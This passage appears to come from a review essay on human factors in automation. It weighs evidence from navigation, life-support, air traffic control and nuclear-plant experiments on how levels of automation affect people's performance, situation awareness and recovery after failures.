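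Marquez and Cummings built a more ambitious kind of explanation into some versions of their lunar planner. It colored each location on the map according to the lowest possible cost of getting from there to the goal. The computer works backwards from the goal, which has a cost of zero. For any other location *x*, it adds the cost of moving to a neighboring location *y* to the remaining cost from *y*, and keeps the smallest total:

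V(*x*) = min over *y* of [c(*x*, *y*) + V(*y*)].

Suppose an astronaut can step onto a ridge at a cost of 5 units, with 20 more to the goal, or into a valley at a cost of 3 units, with 26 more to the goal. The ridge route costs 25 in total and the valley route 29, so the map shows the color for 25. Obstacles get a very high cost and stand out as peaks. Marquez and Cummings expected the colors to help people understand how the computer finds a path and what a detour would cost.

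A map like this can show an astronaut that a proposed path scores only slightly better than one they would prefer for other reasons. But the computer uses the same terrain data to color the map and to choose the path, so if a boulder is missing from the data, both will be wrong and the astronaut can't detect the error by comparing them.

For this reason, Layton and colleagues' suggestions may protect pilots from bad advice better than an explanation of the computer's reasoning would. They propose that the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. They also suggest that the computer warn the pilot when a route passes too close to a developing storm, or withhold that route. They caution that pilots might still fixate on the routes they are shown and miss a better one. A warning would also have to allow for forecast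 errors, or it would fail to appear in exactly the cases where the route-finder goes wrong.

The same question arises for ships that navigate themselves while an operator on shore supervises. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of such ships and proposes a display that adjusts its explanations to the operator's state. The display would show which collision-avoidance rule the computer is following, and how closely two ships will pass and when.

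The standard calculation of passing distance assumes that both ships keep their course and speed. Suppose the operator's ship and another ship approach each other on parallel courses at 10 knots each, 4 nautical miles apart along their course and half a nautical mile (about 930 meters) apart sideways. They will pass at that sideways distance in 12 minutes. If the other ship immediately turns 10 degrees towards the operator's ship, they will pass less than 300 meters apart. Zhang and colleagues also propose maps of how robust a route is, which could show the operator both distances before they approve the plan.

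## Can people find their way after a navigation device is taken away?

People who follow a navigation device usually arrive, but some then struggle to find their way back without it. In an experiment on the streets of Zurich, walkers made more wrong turns on the return trip if the device had pointed out landmarks for them than if they had picked their own. This partly fits the 1995 result, because people managed better alone after doing some of the work themselves. But in Zurich they only picked the landmarks, and the researchers chose the route for everyone.

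### A walk to a friend's house and back

Brügger, Richter and Fabrikant (2019), in *How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?*, asked 64 people, mostly first-year university students, to walk to an imaginary friend's house in a neighborhood they didn't know. The route was about 800 meters long, with 14 intersections and six turns. Everyone carried a tablet that showed the route on a map. The researchers randomly assigned 16 people to each of four versions of the software.

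In two versions, the tablet picked the landmarks. It vibrated near a house, a pair of flagpoles and a bus stop, and displayed a short description of each. In the other two, walkers chose three places themselves and typed a few keywords about them. The versions also differed in how they showed the walker's position. Two always showed it as a blue dot, while the others showed the dot for ten seconds when the walker pressed a button.

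At the friend's house, the walkers had to imagine that they had lost their keys and the battery was dead. They then had to walk back along the same route from memory. They had known that a second task was coming, but not what it was. A researcher followed about ten meters behind and called them back whenever they took a wrong turn.

| Who picked the landmarks | When the dot appeared | Walkers who took a wrong turn, out of 16 | Average wrong turns |
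|---|---|---|---|
| The walker | On request | 3 | 0.25 |
| The walker | Always | 3 | 0.31 |
| The tablet | On request | 10 | 1.00 |
| The tablet | Always | 6 | 0.69 |

Nobody took a wrong turn on the way out. The groups took about the same time, 9.3 minutes on average, even though people who typed keywords had to stop two or three times. The four versions would therefore have scored equally well on a test of routine performance. But on the way back, the number of wrong turns differed significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.034).

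Most of the difference comes from who picked the landmarks. Six of the 32 people who picked their own took a wrong turn, compared with 16 of the 32 whose tablet picked the landmarks. If who picked them had no effect, randomly dividing these 64 people into two equal groups would produce a gap at least this large about 2 percent of the time.

The dot showing people's position mattered less. Thirteen of the 32 people who had to ask for their position took a wrong turn, compared with nine of the 32 who always saw it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it leans against the usual argument for keeping people involved. Brügger and colleagues had expected the version that automated both parts to leave people worst prepared, but it didn't. Which part of the work the tablet did was a better guide to people's errors than how much it did overall.

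All four groups took about 8.3 minutes on average to walk the return trip (*p* = 0.997). A similar difference in accuracy might not have shown up in the decision times from the 1995 experiment. In Zurich, the researcher also limited the effect of errors by correcting them immediately, whereas someone walking alone might have continued the wrong way for several streets.

The walkers didn't seem to realize how little some of them had learned. Before heading back, they rated the task as fairly easy, and afterwards they rated it even easier, although more than a third had taken a wrong turn. The ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups. A designer therefore can't count on people to feel that they need to practice without a device.

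### What did typing a few keywords change?

Brügger and colleagues think that the automatic landmark messages drew people's attention to the tablet at times set by the tablet, while people who picked their own landmarks could keep looking at the street until they were ready to type. The group that performed worst pressed the position button a median of 14 times, compared with 3 in the other group that had the button. Brügger and colleagues suggest that these people kept switching between the map and the street, which interfered with learning.

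That may be part of the explanation, but handling the map a lot can't be enough to cause errors. The group with the fewest errors moved, zoomed and rotated the map about as much as the group with the most. People may also have pressed the button because they were already unsure of the way. Before the experiment, the group with the most errors had rated their own navigation skills lowest on every scale. The differences weren't significant, but this group of 16 could have included a few more people who get lost easily than the other groups did.

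Recordings from eye-tracking glasses don't show whether the people who made errors had spent more time looking at the tablet, because Brügger and colleagues couldn't identify what people were looking at. Only 26 of the 64 recordings were good enough to use, and the researchers ran no statistical tests on them. On the way out, people's eyes rested on one spot for longer near the start and end of the route than in the middle, whichever version they used. On the way back, there was no clear pattern.

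Another possibility is that the typing task worked as a hint. The researchers asked people to write down three locations "relevant for you for this route", which might make anyone pay attention to the route. Preliminary results from an online experiment with 136 people make this plausible (Huston and Hamburger, 2023, *Navigation Aid use and Human Wayfinding*). People explicitly told to learn a route remembered it better than people who only pressed keys to follow directions. The instruction helped whether an experimenter or a computer-generated voice read it out.

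To separate the two explanations, researchers could repeat the Zurich walk and tell half of the people with automatic landmarks that they will have to walk back alone. If those people did as well as the ones who typed keywords, the intention to learn would explain the difference, and a carmaker could keep the automation and find another way to motivate drivers. If they still took more wrong turns, picking the landmarks would matter in itself.

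Burnett and Lee had already raised the problem of artificial motivation in *The Effect of Vehicle Navigation Systems on the Formation of Cognitive Maps* (2005). They objected that earlier studies kept testing drivers' knowledge of an area, which gave them a reason to learn it that ordinary drivers don't have, and that participants had watched videos of a route instead of navigating. They described their own data as preliminary. Later researchers cite the paper for the finding that drivers learned more readily when they navigated more actively, and so should need less time in an area before they can manage without the device.

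Parush, Ahuvia and Erev (2007), whose ideas influenced the Zurich experiment, had people find their way around a virtual building. People learned the building better when they saw their position only on request and had to answer occasional questions about their orientation. The questions have the drawback that Burnett and Lee described, because they suggest to people that they should be learning.

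Asking for their position seems to have helped people in the virtual building but not the walkers in Zurich. Perhaps people in the building had to keep track of where they were between requests, while the walkers could follow the highlighted route and match it to the street signs. If so, a request button helps only when people still have to work out something the rest of the display doesn't show.

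A designer might also change the instructions. *Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems* reports that its modified instructions led people to learn about their surroundings without trying to. This would suit drivers better than a quiz, because most of them only want to reach their destination.

### Do people learn more from a map?

The Zurich experiment had no group without a device, so it can't show whether any of the four versions left people worse off than a paper map would have. Other experiments have made that comparison, with mixed results. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) reviewed 23 studies of GPS in *GPS use and navigation ability*. The table counts the results for people who used a device, or used one more heavily, in the studies that tested their knowledge of an area or their ability to find the way.

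| What researchers tested | Experiments | Studies of people's usual or observed use |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the area | 2 better, 2 worse, 2 no difference | 5 worse |
| Finding the way | 6 better, 2 worse, 1 no difference | 1 better, 1 worse |

Eight of the nine experiments on finding the way tested people while they were using a navigation device. The results seem to favor the devices, but those eight experiments measured routine performance, not how well people manage once the device is gone. In an experiment by Münzer and colleagues (2012), for example, people with turn-by-turn guidance made fewer errors than people with a map or compass, but learned less about the layout of the area. Batch processing in the box game involved a similar trade-off.

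Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) found that while using a GPS device, walkers stopped more often and walked farther than people with a paper map or no aid, though they were just as likely to reach their goals. Afterwards they drew poorer maps than the people with no aid. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, the researchers' explanations were that people weren't used to the technology, the small screen couldn't always show both their position and their destination, and the constant updates encouraged them to stare at it. The first two problems should matter less for someone who uses a modern phone every day, but the third may have become worse.

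Huston and Hamburger describe an experiment by Kelly and colleagues that found no harm from guidance. Everyone first followed turn-by-turn directions along a route. On the second trip, some people had to recall the turns and received corrections, while the others followed the directions again. Both groups knew the route equally well in the final test. This suggests that people can learn a fair amount by following directions twice, and that the extra effort of recall doesn't always improve learning.

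Miola and colleagues combined the results of 18 studies and found an average correlation of −0.18 between GPS use and knowledge of an area. That accounts for about 3 percent of the differences in people's knowledge. The average mixes experiments with studies of people's habits, so it can't be read as the effect of giving someone a device. Only seven of the eleven experiments reported assigning people to conditions at random. The reviewers judged 16 of the 23 studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

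### Years of satellite navigation

A person who follows a device through a neighborhood may fail to learn the neighborhood. Following one everywhere for years might also make a person worse at learning new places, but very little of the evidence on this loss of skill comes from experiments.

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 people in Montreal who drove at least four days a week. They interviewed each driver to estimate lifetime hours of GPS use, then tested how well the drivers learned two virtual mazes without GPS.

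In one maze, twelve paths led away from a central platform, with pyramids, trees and mountains in the distance. People saw two neighboring paths at a time and learned which one led to an object. They could remember that the object was slightly to the right of the pyramids, or learn to go left whenever they saw the pyramids. The researchers then paired each path with its other neighbor. People who knew where the object was could still find it, but those who had learned to go left might take the wrong path. Dahmani and Bohbot compare learning to go left to following turn-by-turn directions.

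People with more lifetime GPS use did slightly worse on the first test with the new pairs (*r* = −0.22), noticed fewer landmarks in the other maze (*r* = −0.26) and drew poorer maps of it (*r* = −0.22). But they learned both mazes as quickly as anyone else. The researchers compared eleven test scores with three measures of GPS use. Nine of the 33 correlations were significant, and all nine linked more use or dependence to worse scores. Chance alone would typically produce one or two significant correlations, but the scores overlap, so the nine results are not independent.

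The researchers invited everyone back about three years later, and 13 people came. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on a later test with the new pairs (*r* = −0.68) and in their map drawing (*r* = −0.52). With so few people, the true correlations could be much weaker, and the plausible range for the first runs from −0.91 to −0.10. GPS use and decline were almost unrelated on the first test with the new pairs (*r* = 0.05).

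These studies can't rule out that people with poor spatial memory use GPS more because they need it. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this because heavy users didn't rate their own sense of direction as worse (*r* = 0.07). But in the same study, people's ratings were a poor guide to their abilities. The ratings weren't significantly associated with any score in the second maze, and in the first maze people who rated themselves highly did worse with the new pairs. A person could have a poor spatial memory, use GPS to compensate, and still say they have a good sense of direction.

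More recent studies don't consistently find the association. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, report no link between relying on GPS and navigation performance. Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, studied 895 people aged 65 or over. Those who used GPS more often rated their ability to orient themselves lower, but they did no worse on objective tests of orientation and memory. If years of use damage spatial memory, we might expect a sample this large to show some sign of it, although many of these drivers rarely used GPS.

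The older drivers who used satellite navigation also drove more, about 6,900 miles a year compared with 5,500 for those who didn't. Morrissey and colleagues suggest that satellite navigation helps people who doubt their sense of direction to keep driving. That is plausible, but people who drive a lot also have more reason to use navigation. If Morrissey and colleagues are right, taking the device away to preserve a driver's skills could lead them to stay at home, where they would get no practice.

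A direct test would randomly assign people to use a device or do without one for several months. The closest experiment in Miola and colleagues' review, by Fajnerová and colleagues (2018), lasted three months and found no effect on how well people found their way or judged directions. The reviewers rated its risk of bias as high, so it is weak evidence that long-term use is safe, though it addresses the question more directly than a correlational study does.

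### A memory of the route is not awareness of the situation

Situation awareness is knowledge of the present situation, which is different from memory of an area. A driver who has crossed the river for ten years may remember every road and still not know that the bridge has just closed. Someone in a strange city can glance at a screen to see where they are and which turn comes next, then forget both within the hour.

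Memory can support awareness, since a walker who recognizes the flagpoles knows which intersection they have reached and can expect the next turn. But SAGAT could give a different result from a walk back. If Brügger and colleagues had stopped people halfway to the friend's house and asked how far away the next turn was, people who had just checked the blue dot might have given the best answers and still taken wrong turns on the way back.

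Recovery can involve much more, as a real case shows. GPS World's *Is reliance on GPS making us lose our mapping minds* mentions a Syrian truck driver who ended up at Gibraltar Point in England instead of Gibraltar, on the south coast of Spain. If someone had entered the wrong Gibraltar, the device may have worked perfectly, like the flight computer that turned the airliner away from Cali.

To recover before arriving, a driver in this position would have to notice a clue, such as a road sign in English or the need to cross the Channel, and realize that it doesn't fit a journey to southern Spain, even though the device still shows them on course. They would then have to work out where they are, find a route they have never driven, and check whether they have enough fuel and driving hours left. Remembering the roads behind them would help only if they turned back.

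Huston and Hamburger attribute such incidents to "human error", because the devices mostly work as intended and people follow them without thinking. That label doesn't explain why people stop checking, even though only the driver can catch a mistaken destination. Huston and Hamburger report that about 82 percent of Americans have received wrong directions from a device, yet 81 percent of American participants in their own survey would rather use one in an unfamiliar place than ask a local resident. People can know that a device is sometimes wrong and still have no reason to doubt it on a particular day.

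The Zurich walkers faced a much easier task than the truck driver. They knew that the tablet was no longer available, so they didn't have to detect a failure. They also knew where they were and where they had to go, they had time to think before they set off, and a researcher told them whenever they went wrong. They only had to choose the right street at each intersection, on a route they had walked a few minutes earlier.

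In a closer match to the 1995 experiment, the tablet would go blank without warning halfway to the friend's house, and people would have to finish the journey. The researchers could record how long each person took to notice, which streets they chose and whether they arrived. Picking their own landmarks might not help people much in that test, because a bus stop they have already passed can help them find the way back but not the way forward.

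## Does the pattern hold across many experiments and in recent ones?

In most experiments, people perform better with more automation while it works and worse after it fails. The evidence that they perform better is strong, but the evidence that they do worse after a failure is more limited. Only nine of the 18 experiments in the main review measured how people coped with a breakdown, and one of those was the 1995 car navigation study itself. A larger experiment from 2025 found the expected delay in air traffic control, but it doesn't show whether the delay begins when a computer gives advice or only when it acts.

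### Eighteen experiments on one scale

Wickens and colleagues call the pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The tasks ranged from process control to air traffic control, so the researchers couldn't average seconds or error counts across them, and few of the papers reported effect sizes in a comparable form.

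Instead, they ranked the conditions within each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by how well people did. Two conditions tied if the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every increase in automation improves the result, −1 if every increase makes it worse, and 0 if there is no overall trend.

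The life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues shows how this works. After the researchers took the aids away, students who had used either of the two less automated aids controlled the oxygen level about equally well, and students who had used the most automated aid did worse. Three aids make three pairs. One pair ties, and in the other two the more automated aid has the worse result, so

τ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) ≈ −0.82.

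In the numerator, 0 is the number of pairs in which more automation led to better results, and 2 is the number in which it led to worse results. Under the root, 3 is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and 2 is the number that differ in results.

The table gives the average tau for each outcome. A negative value is good for workload but bad for awareness and for performance after a failure.

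| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Results with more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 12 better, 3 no difference, 1 worse |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no difference, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 worse, 4 no difference, 2 better |
| Performance after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 little or no difference, 1 better |

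The result for routine performance is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0005). The evidence for the other results is weaker, even though the researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the expected direction. The *p*-value was 0.03 for performance after a breakdown and about 0.05 for awareness. For workload, the published *p*-value is 0.056, but the published test statistic implies about 0.11, so the reduction could easily be due to chance.

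The meta-analysis also includes the 1995 study, so it isn't an independent check on that study's results. The 1995 study has one of the strongest negative results for both awareness and performance after a breakdown (−0.84 for each). Without it, the average for performance shrinks to −0.27 (the *p*-value rises to about 0.07) and the average for awareness shrinks to −0.24 (the *p*-value rises to about 0.1). The other experiments also show lower awareness and worse performance on average, but they don't establish either decline by themselves.

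Rankings also ignore the size of significant differences, so a delay of two seconds counts as much as a delay of two minutes. In a small experiment, a real difference may count as a tie, which would make the lumberjack effect look weaker than it is. The awareness figure combines answers to SAGAT questions with errors such as following wrong advice, on the reasoning that people who follow wrong advice haven't understood the situation. But people can make that error for other reasons, so the figure partly measures behavior.

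The researchers concluded that each increase in automation adds some risk, even at medium levels. This would count against the usual reading of the 1995 study, that intermediate automation offers most of the benefit with little added risk. But rankings can't show whether risk rises with every increase. In the life-support experiment, recovery was equally good with the first two aids and dropped only with the third, yet tau was still −0.82. The difference matters to designers because they would have to weigh every increase if risk rose steadily, but if it stayed flat up to a certain point, they could automate that far without adding risk.

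### Where does the trouble start?

The meta-analysis proposes that the harm rises sharply when automation goes from analyzing information to selecting an action. In the experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The proposed reason is that people remember and understand a situation better when they come up with the action themselves, just as they remember words better when they produce them than when they read them.

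A route aid that only works out the expected delay is analyzing information. Once it recommends the bridge, it is selecting an action, even though the driver can ignore the advice. Decision support in the 1995 sense is therefore on the risky side of this distinction, so giving advice instead of taking over may not protect people.

However, little evidence supports the figure of −0.90. Six experiments crossed the boundary, but only two tested people after a complete breakdown. Both came from the same laboratory in Berlin and used the same simulated life-support system.

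In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the drop occurred only with the aid that carried out repairs, one step after the proposed boundary. The other Berlin experiment compared an aid that diagnosed faults with one that also carried out the repairs, but it didn't include an aid that only recommended actions. It made the comparison once during the day and once after participants had been awake for more than 20 hours. People who had used the more automated aid found it harder to return to manual work at night than during the day, while the other group showed no such difference.

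Neither experiment shows that people recover worse because a computer has recommended an action. If anything, the results suggest that recovery gets worse only once the computer starts carrying actions out. A route aid would then not harm recovery as long as the driver still drives, at least for failures in which the screen goes blank.

In the first experiment, all three aids diagnosed the faults, and students used them for two hours. When the students worked alone again, they diagnosed faults as accurately as they had before using the aids, and faster. The most automated aid hurt only their ability to keep the oxygen level stable by hand, a task the aid had been doing for them. That effect was weak, and it reached significance in a comparison that combined the two less automated groups.

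This partly supports the idea that people recover best at the part of a job they have kept doing. Students got worse at the control work they had given up, but not at diagnosis, even though they had also given up making the first attempt at it. Perhaps checking the aid's diagnosis kept them in practice, since on average they looked at more than 90 percent of the readings needed to confirm it. Similarly, a driver who checks the closure report before taking the recommended bridge may stay able to choose a road without advice.

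The evidence for the boundary is stronger when the aid gives wrong advice. In the icing and command-decision experiments described earlier, wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information. But limiting an aid to analysis doesn't make it safe. Near the end of the life-support experiment, every aid gave one wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students in each group, six followed it when the aid only diagnosed, seven when it also recommended actions, and five when it also carried them out. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

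Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings that contradicted it. They had spent no longer on each reading than usual, while students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking at something without seeing it. If the same happens to drivers, requiring them to open the closure report before they accept a route won't be enough to solve the problem.

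### Does the 1995 ranking survive?

The two available accounts of the 1995 study differ on which level of automation was worst for operators. According to the summary Endsley co-wrote in 2000, people had more trouble recovering after full automation than after the intermediate levels. Manzey and colleagues instead report that the greatest loss was in the group with "consensual AI", the level at which the computer acts if the person agrees.

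The tau of −0.84 for the 1995 study doesn't settle this. Five conditions make ten pairs, and a tau of −0.84 results if three conditions tie and the other seven pairs all favor less automation:

τ = (0 − 7) / √(10 × 7) ≈ −0.84.

The three tied levels could be the intermediate ones, with manual control ahead of them and full automation behind, as in the 2000 summary. They could also be the three most automated levels, with decision support ahead of them. The second reading would fit more easily with what Manzey and colleagues report, because small differences within a tie could put automation by consent last.

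If the first possibility is right, a carmaker would improve recovery by adding a consent button to a fully automated route system. If the second is right, the button would make little difference, and only leaving both the choice and the driving to the person would help. The 2000 summary deserves more weight because Endsley worked on the original study.

Other experiments also leave the ranking uncertain. Lorenz and colleagues found that people recovered better with the more automated of two repair aids. Their work appears twice in the meta-analysis, with taus of −0.33 and 0.33 for recovery. Manzey and colleagues cite it both as favoring higher automation and as resembling their own results.

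Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found a pattern closer to the lumberjack effect. They asked 36 people to move a simulated robotic arm like those used in space. One kind of automation recommended camera views, and another helped control the arm's path. When nothing failed, people performed better and had a lower workload the more of the task the automation handled. When either the path control or a separate hazard-avoidance system failed, performance suffered severely with the more advanced automation.

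Li and colleagues concluded that a medium stage of automation seems preferable. Some of the same researchers warned against such simple advice in the meta-analysis. The two positions are compatible if a medium stage is a reasonable compromise that still carries some risk. Giving up a little speed in every maneuver to avoid one collision is an easy choice for a robotic arm next to a spacecraft, but a much less obvious one for a driver who can stop and look at a map.

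### Missed conflicts in simulated air traffic control

The largest of these experiments is also one of the most recent. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested 204 students, 102 with each of two aids. The older experiments had far fewer people per condition, and a group of 14 was not unusual.

The students managed aircraft crossing a section of airspace on a simulated radar screen, usually with about eight aircraft in view. They had to accept aircraft as they arrived, hand them off as they left, and prevent conflicts. Two aircraft were in conflict if they would come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. To find a conflict, a student had to look for aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and estimate how close they would pass.

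With the less automated aid, the computer highlighted every pair of aircraft that met the first two conditions. Some of these pairs would pass at a safe distance, so students still had to judge which were in conflict and send one aircraft to a new altitude. With the more automated aid, the computer found the conflicts and resolved them itself by instructing one aircraft to climb 1,000 feet. It recorded each instruction in a log on a second screen.

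All participants first practiced for half an hour without automation, then worked through three half-hour scenarios with a total of 30 conflicts. The automation handled 24 correctly and missed the same six in both groups. Participants got no alert when it missed one. The less automated aid failed to highlight the pair of aircraft, and the more automated aid left both aircraft where they were.

Students with the more automated aid took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts the computer missed. An airliner flying at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum sideways separation. The difference was 0.46 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small to medium. If we picked one student at random from each group, the one with less automation would be faster about 63 percent of the time.

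The groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved (*p* = 0.14). More automation made people slower to step in, but the experiment doesn't show that it made them more likely to miss the problem altogether. The times also include only the conflicts that students resolved, so they don't measure how long the others went unnoticed.

This is the best evidence so far that a higher degree of automation delays recovery, and it comes from a different laboratory and task than the 1995 study. It also involves a harder kind of failure. In the car navigation experiment, people had to decide without the expert system, whereas the students in the airspace simulation had to notice that the system had missed something while it was still running. The 12.1 seconds could include both time spent noticing the failure and time spent working out what to do. A blank screen would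 remove much of the delay in noticing, but not the delay in working out what to do.

Several things could explain why students with the less automated aid were faster. They had been judging pairs of aircraft and changing altitudes throughout, so they had more practice and more reason to keep watching. They also raised more false alarms about aircraft that would have passed safely, and that difference was larger than the difference in speed (0.63 standard deviations). Some of their advantage may therefore come from acting on weaker evidence. In a real control room, an unnecessary change of altitude wastes fuel and could create another conflict.

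Griffiths and colleagues didn't measure situation awareness, so they can't say whether it explains the delay. They also didn't compare routine conflict detection between the groups. The experiment shows that people recover faster with less automation than with more, but because no group worked manually throughout, it doesn't show whether the less automated aid slowed them down compared with having no aid.

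For a route aid, the most important gap is that the experiment did not test an aid that recommends an action and leaves the person to take it, as a route aid does. One aid highlighted pairs of aircraft, and the other carried out the solution. A further test could use an aid that displayed "climb C53 to 38,000 feet" and waited for the student to enter the instruction. If students with this aid were as fast as those who only saw highlighted pairs, the advice would be harmless for this kind of failure, and the delay would come from having the aid carry out the action.

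### Workload, fatigue and trust

Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students every three minutes to rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement, to see whether these ratings could predict who would cope badly with the next failure. If so, a system might adjust its level of automation before anything went wrong.

People were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload had been higher than usual for them. Each extra point of workload on the ten-point scale made success 1.75 times less likely, and each extra point of fatigue made it 1.4 times less likely. These relationships didn't differ detectably between the two aids.

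In this experiment, people coped worse when they felt busier, even with the more automated aid. This complicates a common explanation of the out-of-the-loop problem, that automation leaves people with too little to do and their attention drifts. Too little work may still cause trouble during a long quiet shift, which half-hour scenarios with aircraft arriving constantly can't reproduce.

The results for trust are harder to interpret. When students trusted the automation more than usual, they were 1.36 times more likely to resolve the next conflict it missed. An earlier experiment by the same group, also with 102 students using the more automated aid, found that increased trust slowed people down. The new experiment reproduced neither that result nor an earlier finding that some people responded faster as they became more tired. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that higher trust may sometimes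 mean a person has learned to predict when the automation will fail. If a carmaker lowered the level of automation whenever a driver reported high trust, it would be relying on a relationship that changed direction between experiments.

### Does the pattern apply to experts and complex work?

Most of the people in these experiments were students who had learned the task a few hours earlier. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning's main complaint is that designers can't use such results for complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested people other than students, and one of those gave military staff a task outside their expertise. The four show little sign of the expected trade-off, but they provide very little evidence either way because only one, with air traffic controllers, measured how people performed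 after a complete breakdown. Jamieson and Skraaning add that some airlines tried to write policies around a fixed scale of automation levels and gave up, because pilots can switch an aircraft's automatic functions on and off in many combinations.

Jamieson and Skraaning were responding to an essay by Kaber, who had already accepted that experiments on levels of automation give inconsistent results. By their account, Kaber proposed describing the levels in finer detail and continuing to use them until researchers had something better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will fix a concept that has predicted so little. After this exchange, Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, called levels of automation "not the only factor in design" and recommended using them early in a project, alongside methods that examine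 the work itself and how people adapt to it. This more modest position is sensible, but it leaves open whether the levels predict anything in complex work.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning describe an experiment with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different amounts of help from a computer. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the usual prediction. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure didn't appear.

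Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test. The failure was a plant valve that didn't close, while the computer that helped with the procedures kept working. In the river example, this is like closing the bridge but leaving the route aid on. A driver with a good aid may well cope better with a closed bridge, but that doesn't show how they would manage if the aid broke.

The measure of awareness was also unusual because it asked crews how important various readings were, not what the readings were at the time. An experienced driver can know that the fuel gauge matters on a long detour without knowing that the tank is nearly empty. The crews' own ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did follow the expected pattern, and Wickens and colleagues think the original analysis gave those ratings too little weight.

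Finally, only eight crews took part. With that number, a simple comparison of two levels has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times as large as its spread from crew to crew. A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed, so finding no significant harm isn't good evidence that there was none. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question of complex work remains open.

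Jamieson and Skraaning are right that nobody should apply figures from student experiments to a control room. Their own experiment matters to a plant designer because plant faults are a large part of what crews deal with. But it doesn't show that experts are unaffected when the aid itself fails or gives wrong advice. The professional pilots in the icing experiment, for example, often followed wrong recommendations.

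### When do the savings outweigh the failures?

Even if more automation always makes failures worse, it may be worth having if failures are rare enough. A simple sum shows how rare. Suppose an aid saves *b* seconds each time it works and costs *c* extra seconds each time it fails, and it fails in a share *p* of cases. It saves time overall if

(1 − *p*)*b* > *pc*, or *p* < *b* / (*b* + *c*).

In an invented example, a route aid saves a driver 2 seconds at each junction where it works, and each failure delays them by 60 seconds while they work out where to go. The aid saves time overall only if its failure rate is below 2 / 62, or about 3.2 percent. Over 1,000 junctions with a failure rate of 1 percent, the driver saves 990 × 2 − 10 × 60 = 1,380 seconds, or 23 minutes. At 5 percent, they lose 50 × 60 − 950 × 2 = 1,100 seconds, or about 18 minutes.

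The same calculation can compare two degrees of automation, with *b* as the extra time the higher degree saves when it works and *c* as the extra time it loses when it fails. In the air traffic experiment, the more automated aid failed in 20 percent of conflicts, and each failure lost 12.1 seconds more than a failure of the other aid. To break even, it had to save an extra 0.2 × 12.1 / 0.8 ≈ 3 seconds on each of the remaining conflicts. It probably saved more than that, because students with the other aid had to judge each highlighted pair and change an altitude by hand.

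By this reasoning, even an aid that misses one conflict in five would be worthwhile, which no air traffic controller would accept. The sum gives every second equal weight, but 12 seconds saved while two aircraft are far apart don't make up for 12 seconds lost while they are converging. An average delay of 60 seconds can also describe very different risks. Every driver might lose a minute, or most might lose nothing while a few drive for an hour in the wrong direction.

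The calculation also assumes that the driver notices the failure. If the aid confidently recommends a closed bridge, the driver goes there and loses the full 40 minutes from the river example, instead of spending a minute recovering at the junction. With *c* at 2,400 seconds, the limit drops to less than 0.1 percent, or about one failure in 1,200 junctions, so an aid could easily meet the limit for blank screens but exceed the one for wrong advice.

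The failure rate and the harm from each failure are also related. People who rarely see an aid fail may check it less and lose practice, so each failure does more harm. Suppose one aid fails 3 percent of the time and wastes 60 seconds per failure, while another fails only 0.5 percent of the time but wastes 600 seconds because its users have stopped paying attention. The first still saves a little time. The second loses time, because it breaks even at a failure rate of 2 / 602, or about 0.33 percent. Making an aid more reliable could therefore leave its users worse off if their readiness fell quickly enough.

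Failures may also come at the worst moments. Kaber points out that car automation tends to take over the frequent, simpler hazards first, leaving the driver with rare, difficult ones that require skills the driver no longer practices. A flood that closes the bridge might also cut off the closure reports. Measurements taken in quiet conditions would then greatly underestimate the harm from a failure.

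It is also hard for a designer to tell whether an aid meets its limit. The aid would have to get through about 92 junctions without a failure to give 95 percent confidence that its failure rate was below 3.2 percent. For a limit of one in 1,200, it would have to get through about 3,600 junctions in a row without giving wrong advice, in conditions like those its users will face.

The sum omits some possible benefits of automation. The saving of 2 seconds covers only the time spent deciding, not the minutes that a better route can save. Automation may also free attention for other tasks. Eight experiments in the meta-analysis reported how well people did at a second task while the automation was working. People did better with more automation in three experiments and no differently in the other five.
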